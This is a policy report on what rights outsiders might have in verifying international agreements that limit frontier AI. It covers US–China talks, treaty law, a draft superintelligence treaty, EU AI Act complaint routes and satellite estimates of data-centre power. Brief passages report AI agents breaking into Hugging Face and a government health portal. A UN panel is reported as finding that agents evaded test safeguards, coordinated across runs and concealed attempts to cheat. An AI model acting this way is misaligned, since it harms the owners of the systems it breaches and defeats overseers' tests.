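# Third-party participation rights in verifying international AI agreements

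## What would be verified, and who counts as a third party?

Third-party participation rights are rights that an international agreement gives to those outside it: states that have not joined, companies, experts and private individuals. Here the agreement would limit frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and the rights would concern verification, which means checking that member states comply. Researchers have drafted model agreements, including one on superintelligence, and governments have begun discussions. As of December 2026, however, no agreement with a system for verifying limits on frontier AI appears to be in force, so these rights still have to be designed.

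A state that joins the agreement is a party. The organisation that receives the parties' declarations, carries out or coordinates inspections and reports on compliance is the verification body. Everyone else is a third party, including a neighbouring state that has not joined, a chip manufacturer, a campaign group or a whistleblowing engineer. Since only states join, a company such as OpenAI is a third party even when its home government is a party and inspectors would be checking the company's own conduct.

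An agreement could limit how developers train models, the hardware they use, or what they do with the finished models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and a treaty could cap the computation used in any one such run. It could instead cap the number of chips in one place, or require owners to register every cluster above a certain size. Or it could leave training unrestricted and forbid the wide release of a model until evaluators have judged its risks to international security manageable.

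The cap on training runs and the cap on clusters are linked, because the size of a run depends on how many chips it uses and for how long. Analysts usually measure chips in "H100-equivalents", after the Nvidia H100, an AI chip. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run of 10^26 operations would then take 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or some 2.9 million chip-days. That is 29,000 H100s for a hundred days, drawing roughly 40 megawatts including cooling, or 2,900 of them for a little under three years. With only a cap on clusters, a developer could still complete a large run by using fewer chips for longer, while a cap on runs is hard to enforce without knowing where the chips are. Limits on release pose a different problem, because inspectors can learn almost nothing from counting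 chips about which tests a developer ran before putting a model on sale.

Verification would probably begin with declarations, in which each party lists its large data centres, its chips and its biggest training runs. The other methods are meant to catch a false or incomplete list. Inspectors could track chips from the factory and compare sales with declared stocks. They could monitor chip use through security features built into the chip or separate devices attached to it, ideally without exposing the model. They could visit sites on a schedule, or at short notice over a specific doubt (a challenge inspection). They could also interview staff and run whistleblower programmes. Each party would also have its own satellites and signals intelligence, known as national technical means, which the Cold War powers used to count each other's missiles. These methods fail in different ways, so a party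 that cheated would have to defeat several at once. The weak point is the hardware for monitoring chips, much of which nobody has yet built or seriously tried to break.

### Where the United States and China stand

The two leading AI powers have begun talks on AI. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also lead their countries' trade negotiations, held the first session of an AI dialogue in September 2026, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. At the close of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. Neither side accepted any limit on its AI. President Donald Trump told reporters that the United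 States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The incident channel is the closest thing to a commitment that someone might one day verify. Bessent described it as a way for either government to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each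 other.

Triolo's example of a likely trigger was an AI agent, a model acting on its own, that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health portal. Hugging Face is a private company, and Australia is not part of the US–China dialogue. Nothing the two governments have announced would let Hugging Face or Australia use the channel.

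Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is broader and vaguer, with Xi calling for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and for AI to remain under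 human control, without singling out weapons.

The Shenzhen understanding can hardly be verified as it stands. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that key terms were undefined. "Involved" might mean that an officer chose the target, or only that an officer pressed a key four seconds after a machine chose it. The two look the same from a satellite. The evidence would be in command procedures and logs, which armed forces guard very closely.

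The incident channel is somewhat easier to verify, because an incident often leaves a victim who can compare what happened with what the responsible government reported. But until the two sides agree on what they must report, a government that stays silent breaks no commitment. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers a speech in which Bessent also said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing models before release. Such an exchange sets no limit for an inspector to check.

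*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next session. There seems to be no public account of whether it took place. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought even before Shenzhen that the September results might be close to the most the relationship could support. If McGuire is right, a treaty with inspectors is some way off.

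### States, firms and individuals outside the treaty

If the two countries did conclude an agreement anyway, every other state would be a non-party, and some of these states matter a great deal. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and US restrictions keep its newest models out of China, according to *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI*, a UDN report on the Dutch foreign minister's visit to Beijing. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory used with them.

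The places that host the chips are more scattered. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres in third countries. A training run in such a data centre could breach a US–China treaty even though it took place outside both countries.

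The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies the basic rules on outside states. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Under Article 35, an obligation arises only if the parties intend to create it and the outside state accepts it expressly and in writing. Under Article 36, a right arises if the parties intend to confer it on a state, a group of states or all states, and the outside state assents. The law presumes this assent unless there is some sign to the contrary or the treaty provides otherwise. The United States and China therefore could not oblige Malaysia to admit inspectors without its written acceptance, but they could include a clause allowing Malaysia to submit evidence or demand a review without having to sign anything.

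A state that uses such a right must follow the conditions set in the treaty (Article 36), so the parties could require confidentiality or a minimum standard of evidence. They could also revoke the right later, unless it is established that they intended it to be irrevocable without that state's consent (Article 37). A careful drafter would settle that point in the text. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, whereas China is a party, so between the two these rules would have to apply as customary law. Lawyers widely accept Article 34 as custom, but the status of Article 36's presumption of assent is less settled.

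Taiwan is an awkward case because the Convention's rules concern states, and Beijing does not accept that Taiwan is one. A clause granting rights to "all states" would, on China's reading, exclude the place where most of the relevant chips are made. The World Trade Organization got round this problem by admitting Taiwan in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and APEC does so by having "member economies" rather than member states. An AI agreement would need a similar formula, or would have to deal with TSMC directly as a company.

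Articles 34 to 36 do not cover companies and individuals, but a treaty can still give them rights if its parties intend it to. In the LaGrand case of 2001, the International Court of Justice held that the treaty on consular relations gave rights to detained foreigners themselves, although Germany, their home state, brought the claim. The parties to an AI agreement could write such rights into the treaty or leave them to the verification body's rules of procedure, which are easier to adopt and to abolish. To impose duties on companies, a party passes a law that binds the firms in its jurisdiction.

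### The steps of participation

What might these rights consist of? Imagine that a Malaysian electricity company notices a customer, on paper a small web-hosting business, drawing a steady 40 megawatts day and night. The company suspects an undeclared training cluster under the control of a party. The agreement might allow it to do any of the following, in rough order of strength:

1. Submit evidence. The company may send in its meter readings. The verification body has to accept delivery, and need do nothing else.
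2. Get a reply. The body has to tell the company, within a fixed time and perhaps with reasons, whether it will act.
3. Be heard. Before reaching a conclusion, the body has to consider what the company has to say, on paper or in person.
4. Trigger a review. The body has to open an examination, whether or not its staff think the matter worth their time.
5. Attend or intervene. If the matter becomes a case between states, the company may sit in on hearings, see documents or make arguments of its own.
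6. Appeal. The company may ask some other authority to overturn a decision, for instance a refusal to open a review.

The right to trigger a review is the largest step, because it lets someone outside the verification body decide how its inspectors spend their time. The rights can be granted separately, since third parties want different things. The owner of the data centre is also a third party, and would care far more about a hearing and an appeal than about the power to start reviews. An employee who reports in secret may want a reply but have good reason to avoid a hearing. Even the right to submit evidence has some value, since without it a cautious official could send the meter readings back unread.

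### Open, filtered and restricted participation

Agreements can be sorted by who may submit evidence and who may trigger a review. Under open participation, anyone may trigger a review, so if the electricity company files its meter readings in the proper form, the inspectors have to take up the case. Under filtered participation, anyone may submit evidence, but the verification body chooses what to pursue. It might check the readings against satellite images and then drop the matter because the building's heat looks like that of an aluminium works. Under restricted participation, only parties to the agreement may submit evidence or trigger a review, so the company would have to persuade a party, such as the United States or China, to act on its readings.

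Almost any system would have some admissibility screening, a first check that decides whether a submission is examined. Whether participation is open or filtered depends on how much discretion the screeners have. Participation is still open if they may check only that a complaint is signed, dated and about a site the treaty covers, and must open a review of any complaint that passes. Once they may reject a complaint because it seems unimportant or because the inspectors are busy, participation is filtered.

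Restricted participation would be unusually narrow in a treaty between two countries, because each party could be accused only by the other. He Lifeng and Bessent currently run the AI dialogue within the same consultation mechanism they use to negotiate tariffs, so either might decide that one doubtful data centre in Malaysia was not worth a quarrel over trade.

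## What rights do AI proposals and laws give outsiders now?

Two texts are detailed enough to test. One is a draft treaty on superintelligence that no government has adopted. The other is the EU AI Act, which is law in 27 countries. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit which argues that AI far more capable than humans, built with anything like today's methods, would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents fifteen articles with a commentary, as an illustration of what governments might negotiate. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations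 and require owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility. These limits are very low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the permitted computation to train its V3 model in 2024. A 40-megawatt cluster of 29,000 H100s, like the one the Malaysian electricity company might suspect, could reach the training limit in about a day if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

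Article III of the draft treaty puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The council appoints the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which handles verification, and sets that body's budget. The council decides by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The council may invite selected parties to join its discussions and see sensitive information. A country such as Britain could therefore sign the treaty and accept inspectors but still need an invitation to take part in those discussions or see that information.

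Scher and colleagues defend the small council because no agreement would work without the United States and China, and because rules that need few signatures are easier to revise when the technology changes. For Taiwan, they suggest an arrangement like the one it already has for nuclear material, under which it admits international inspectors without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan would declare itself bound by the AI agreement and open to inspection. They do not suggest giving Taiwan a right to complain about anyone else.

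Article X gives individuals more rights. It protects anyone who, in good faith, gives the coalition or a party credible information about a violation, or about other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. The definition covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and "other persons with material information". Their family members and close associates are also protected. Parties must prevent retaliation, treat non-disclosure agreements as void where they would block a report, and offer asylum. The technical body must run confidential reporting channels that allow anonymous reports.

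This generosity has a practical reason. In an earlier report from the same institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective for checking a wide range of claims. Most of the other methods in the report still needed years of research and development.

The whistleblower protection has two gaps, however. First, Article X also orders the technical body to pass all the information it receives to the United States and China. If an engineer reported a hidden cluster in China, Beijing might have the report within days. The same article allows the technical body to disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, and the draft does not settle which rule prevails. Second, retaliation counts as a violation of the treaty, but only a party can raise a violation,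 and on a plain reading the council can confirm one only by consensus. If the authorities punished an engineer in Shanghai or Seattle, another government would have to take up the case, and the offending government would have to vote to confirm its own violation.

The same voting rule weakens challenge inspections. Any party may request one. The council may also propose one based on analysis by the technical body's Information Consolidation division, which is how an outsider's evidence could lead to a site visit. The council can first ask parties or non-parties for more information, or it can drop the matter. If it approves an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. But approval requires the council's consensus, and no clause excludes the suspect from the vote, so either of the two founding members could refuse an inspection of itself. The draft's cap of 20 inspections a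 year in any one party's territory might therefore hardly matter. The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

Under Article XI, only parties may make complaints about compliance. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer does not settle the matter, the complaining party can take it to the council, which may demand extra monitoring, require the accused to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The deadlines protect only the complaining party, and a company or non-party that supplied the original evidence has no right to see the answer.

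### Surveillance of non-parties, and force against them

The draft mostly subjects non-parties to scrutiny. Article VI sets a presumption against parties selling them AI chips. Article X forbids parties from interfering with the national technical means that other parties use for verification. It also encourages, but does not require, parties to help detect dangerous AI work in non-party countries and to support one another's surveillance of those countries.

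Article XII goes much further. Any party may take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, if there is credible evidence that a state or other actor, whether or not a party, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits, or is about to. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. But the threshold is low. Article II counts AI development that exceeds the training limits without authorisation as an attempt to build superintelligence, so running the Malaysian cluster for a day could be enough.

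A party that uses force must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The council reviews the action, but nobody has to approve it in advance. Under the draft, either the United States or China could decide alone to destroy a building, although both must agree before inspectors can enter it.

Scher and colleagues reply that states will act in self-defence whatever a treaty provides, and that explicit rules deter violations and make abuse less likely. They may be right about deterrence, but a mistaken attack would leave a non-party with very little recourse under the agreement. Suppose an attacker mistook the heat of a Malaysian aluminium works for that of a data centre and struck the works. Article XI lets parties complain about the misuse of protective actions, but Malaysia would not be a party, and no article gives it a hearing before or after the strike.

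Malaysia would still have its rights under the UN Charter, since a treaty between other states cannot remove them. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long disputed whether that right covers an attack that has not yet happened, and a training run is much further from an armed attack than troops massing at a border. Malaysia could take its case to the Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto.

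Under Article XV, a country leaving the treaty must give twelve months' notice and either hand over its large clusters or permanently disable them. After that, like any other non-party, it would have no right to complain and could still be subject to force.

### What could three outsiders do with good evidence?

Suppose that China was a party to the agreement, and that the Malaysian government, an American AI company and an independent analyst each had strong evidence that a Chinese firm secretly controlled the cluster.

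Malaysia could send in its customs records and electricity data, but no article gives a non-party state a reporting channel of its own. The only provision for hearing from Malaysia lets the council ask it for information, which Malaysia could decline to give. A Malaysian customs officer who sent the same file would be better placed, because the definition of a whistleblower includes public officials. Malaysia could send its own police into the building, which treaty inspectors could not enter without its consent, but it could not make China explain itself. To do that, it would have to persuade a party to raise the matter, or sign the treaty and accept the 16-chip limit at home. Scher and colleagues want every country to join, so they may see this as a useful incentive.

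The American company's engineers could report as whistleblowers, but the company itself could not, because Article X protects individuals. An accused competitor might also question the engineers' good faith, since their employer would gain from an inspection. Under Article VIII, one division of the technical body answers questions from researchers and organisations about the limits on research. This is the closest the draft comes to owing an outsider a reply, but it sets no deadline, and the answer would explain the rules, not what the Chinese firm had done. The company would do better to go to the US government, which could raise a concern under Article XI and vote in the council. The company would also depend on the government if it were itself the suspect, because the draft gives firms no hearing of their own.

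The analyst, working from commercial satellite images and building permits, would fit the definition of a whistleblower fairly well. They could report anonymously and would be protected from retaliation in every country that is party to the agreement, but not in Malaysia. If the Information Consolidation division found the images convincing, it could present its analysis to the council, but an inspection would then need China's consent. In the terms used earlier, submission is filtered and triggering is restricted.

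None of the three would be entitled to an acknowledgement, a decision or reasons. This may be an oversight, as Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes. Adding a duty to acknowledge submissions and report the outcome would take a sentence or two. The consensus rule would be much harder to change, because it gives the United States and China the control that might persuade them to sign.

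### Complaints under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, does much of what a verification body would do for an international agreement. It obtains documents from developers, evaluates models and decides which suspicions to pursue. The comparison is imperfect because the Act regulates companies, and the governments that apply it already share a court and a legal system. Makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

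Article 85 of the EU AI Act gives outsiders the broadest right. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, usually a national regulator, without showing personal harm. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to investigate it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law of July 2026, changed who receives some of these complaints. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the AI Office alone now supervises AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, such as YouTube and TikTok. With some exceptions, it also supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. People can complain about any of these systems through a single EU form. CADE Project's *European Commission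 introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* confirms that both individuals and organisations may use the form, but only for matters within the AI Office's remit.

As PPC Land notes, the form excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of general-purpose model makers. Those duties include technical documentation and a copyright policy. For models that pose "systemic risk", they also include safety evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity. These duties are the part of the Act closest to what a frontier AI treaty might verify. A member of the public who suspects that a developer skipped its safety tests therefore cannot use the form to report it.

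Article 89 of the EU AI Act gives the right to complain about a breach to "downstream providers", companies that build AI products on somebody else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them to email a signed form that shows why they qualify and explains the alleged breach, with evidence where possible. The sender gets a reference number, and a notice if the complaint is ineligible or outside the AI Office's remit. The Commission sets no deadline for deciding how to act on an eligible complaint.

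Downstream providers are well placed to notice missing documentation, but they have reason not to complain. A small company would be accusing a supplier its product depends on, and the channel does not accept anonymous complaints. PPC Land notes that the model maker can gain access to the file when it defends itself, and that the Commission keeps the complainant's personal data for ten years after closing the case. People with a professional connection to a provider can use a separate, anonymous whistleblower tool.

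The Act would help neither the American company nor the analyst much. The company could use Article 89 only if it built products on its competitor's model, which is unlikely between leading laboratories. The analyst has no formal way to complain about a breach of the model rules. A campaign group might qualify by putting a small chatbot on the market, if the AI Office accepted that as sufficient, but this would be an odd condition for being heard on safety tests. The other option is to convince the Act's scientific panel.

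### How an expert alert works

The Commission appointed 60 independent experts to this panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve two-year renewable terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of an EU country or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, so up to twelve can come from elsewhere. Members act in a personal capacity and may not work for an AI provider.

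Article 90 allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Any member of the panel may start preparing an alert. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing, at which outside researchers or companies could present evidence. The Commission must publish the names of those who took part and the conclusions. The alert must identify a contact at the company, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

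A majority of all the members must then approve it, so with every seat filled an alert needs 31 votes. An absence has the same effect as a vote against, unless the panel's own rules treat silence as consent, as the regulation permits. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert is not complete until that information arrives. After informing the board of member-state representatives, the Office can demand documents, evaluate the model or require the company to make changes. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

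The European Commission justifies the majority vote by citing the consequences an alert could have for the company. That concern is fair, but 31 votes is a high bar when the experts may not have seen the company's internal documents. To obtain documents for one of the panel's tasks, its designated member needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 votes, and the AI Office must then agree that the request is necessary and proportionate. Pay is another obstacle, because an expert who starts an alert independently works unpaid. The regulation provides fees only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

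Even a successful vote cannot compel an investigation. The AI Office must decide within a fixed time, but it may decide to close the alert. It has to give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but the regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert. Still, an analyst in Europe could take evidence to a specialist on the panel, who could put it to a vote without any government's permission. The draft superintelligence agreement does not provide a similar route.

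There seems to be no public record of a qualified alert. The AI Office first used its new powers on 29 August 2026 to send formal information requests to model makers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

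No public information connects these requests to a complaint or an alert. The AI Office hardly needed a tip about the missing summaries, since anyone could look for them and see that they were missing. A skipped safety test is much harder to detect from outside, and four months of enforcement is too short to tell whether complaints or alerts will reveal such cases.

### The Council of Europe convention and newer proposals

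The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe may join, and the United States was among the first to sign. Under Article 14, each party must give people an effective way to complain to the competent domestic authorities when an AI system significantly affects their human rights. This might help someone wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm, but probably not an analyst who has photographs of somebody else's data centre.

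Under the convention, governments report to a Conference of the Parties. Article 23 lists cooperation with outside groups among the Conference's purposes, "including through public hearings where appropriate". The convention creates no international body to receive individual complaints, and parties settle disputes among themselves by negotiation or other peaceful means. They need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, an exception that could cover much of what a frontier AI agreement would most need to check.

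Proposals for new institutions cover membership more fully than evidence from outsiders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an international agency to monitor national AI rules, backed by an agreement to deny advanced chips to any state without a certified regime. In those national regimes, independent auditors might assess a company's plans before a large training run. These auditors would have a defined job and access to the company, but they would have to be appointed, which does little for outsiders who have evidence but no appointment.

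In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) favour a system centred on the United Nations, with representation for all countries and defined responsibilities for companies and other groups. The report's contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ZTE, so some of the firms that such a system would oversee had a say in the proposal. Influencing a proposal before any agreement exists does not guarantee a firm or anyone else a hearing in a later dispute.

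The newest initiative followed the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, 22 countries adopted a declaration on the margins of the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI must remain under human control and that an independent supervisory body is needed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also drew attention to a call for states to explore an institution that could "enable verification". Both the declaration and the call state aims but include no procedure for submitting evidence.

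The UN's scientific panel on AI found in a brief on the attack that agents had evaded test safeguards, coordinated across separate runs and concealed attempts to cheat. Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel. The panel can publish findings on a private company's conduct without waiting for a government to complain, but neither OpenAI nor the United States has any duty to respond to them.

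## What can outsiders know that inspectors may miss?

The Malaysian electricity company knows little about its customer except that it draws 40 megawatts day and night. Data centres use power at a steady rate, but so do aluminium works and cryptocurrency mines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. To support an accusation with the meter readings, someone would also have to establish what machines are in the building, who controls them and what they are computing. An analyst with satellite pictures may be able to identify the machines, and a chip seller may know who bought them, but perhaps only an employee could say what they compute.

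### Satellite pictures and public records

A recent high-resolution satellite picture costs between a hundred and several thousand dollars, which a university or campaign group can afford occasionally. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used such pictures, along with free ones, to examine two well-known sites, including a 100-megawatt data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and later pictures suggested that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

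The second site was Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to the study, xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines, but photographs taken in spring 2025 from a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite picture from that October showed 12. Outsiders might help a verification body in much the same way, by checking the number a company declares against their own count.

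However, turbines stand outdoors, and the location of Colossus was already well known. The Federation of American Scientists did not measure an error rate, and two famous buildings would be too few to estimate one. It focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and found that images are better for tracking construction than for monitoring a finished building. It also warned that images may not be enough to find a data centre whose location has not been reported.

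The nearest thing to a census of AI data centers is a map by Epoch AI, a research group, which the study's author had worked on. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* launched the map in November 2025 with 13 American sites. A year later it listed 96 sites in several countries, with chips and servers able to draw 15.1 gigawatts in total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the map covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

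The analysts first look for candidate sites in news reports, company statements and older databases. They then check satellite pictures for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Next they count the cooling units and estimate each one's capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans. The power that the computing equipment draws follows from a simple formula:

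IT power = (capacity of one cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the building converts to about 212 megawatts. To estimate the number of chips, they divide the power by the amount one chip needs, including its share of the power for the server and network. If they do not know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner has been buying.

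In principle, the cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two either way. When Epoch AI compared its results with other evidence, they came to between 77% and 118% of the reference value, and it expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy a little, because the analysts had adjusted their model to fit the reference data after larger errors early on. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they also mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

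An estimate that is off by a factor of 1.4 is good enough for journalism but rather loose for a treaty. If a party declared 100 megawatts for a site that really drew 140, the discrepancy would fall within the normal error. The extra 40 megawatts would be enough to run the suspected cluster in Malaysia.

Analysts can also study sites in China, with more effort. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 170 megawatts of computing equipment by August 2026, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The analysts relied partly on coloured smears on the cooling fans to judge that buildings were in use. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade leaves a coloured fringe. The analysts also noted water vapour and parked cars, and used a local government notice to estimate when the next building would open.

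Still, only three of the 86 sites on an earlier version of the map were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on the same data, attributes this to the limits of open sources. American local governments often post building and air-quality permits online. In an agreement between the United States and China, open-source evidence might therefore reveal more about American sites than about Chinese ones, and American negotiators would probably notice the imbalance.

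### From a 100-megawatt site to 16 chips

Satellites could not be used to enforce the 16-chip limit in the draft superintelligence treaty, because a cluster that small draws too little power for them to detect. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts alone and 150 megawatts with the surrounding equipment, and the larger figure works out to 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten use about one kilowatt per chip. Sixteen chips would therefore draw between 16 and 24 kilowatts, about as much as two home chargers for electric cars. A 100-megawatt site draws roughly 4,000 to 6,000 times as much and would hold between 67,000 and 100,000 H100s.

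Nearly all of this power turns into heat, and satellites can see the equipment that removes it. At 10 megawatts, a data centre needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At one megawatt, it can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning, and 16 fit in two servers in the corner of an office.

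The table also shows how long each cluster would take to reach two possible limits on a training run, if every chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite might see | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16–24 kW | Nothing unusual | 5 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 100–150 kW | A container with air conditioning | 10 months | 80 years |
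| 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | A campus with its own substation | 7 hours | 1 month |

Satellites are therefore most useful for enforcing a loose limit. To exceed 10^26 operations within a year, a cheater would need about 8,000 chips, close to the size at which the cooling becomes easy to notice. The draft treaty's limit is 10^24, which the container could reach in ten months. Some analysts want strict limits because they expect dangerous models to need less computation in future, but a lower limit can be broken with a smaller cluster, which is harder to see.

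Even the 10-megawatt threshold is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on a single analysis, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample. Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a country the size of China. Scher and Thiergart doubted that satellite pictures could distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

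All this assumes that nobody is hiding the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. Teague and colleagues considered whether someone could hide a cluster of the larger size on the seabed, where satellites would probably miss its heat except in shallow, calm water. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be much harder because many faults need a technician to fix them by hand. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted about every three hours. Building the site might also attract attention, because only perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and commercial ships carry transponders that outsiders can follow. A state hiding a cluster would more likely put it underground or in a building that looks like a factory.

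Even a very sharp image of a data centre cannot show what the chips are computing. The fans turn the same way whether the machines are training a forbidden model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. An outside analyst might therefore produce good evidence of an undeclared data centre, but only weak evidence that someone had exceeded a training limit, and no evidence that a developer had skipped a safety test.

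### Employees and a room to talk in

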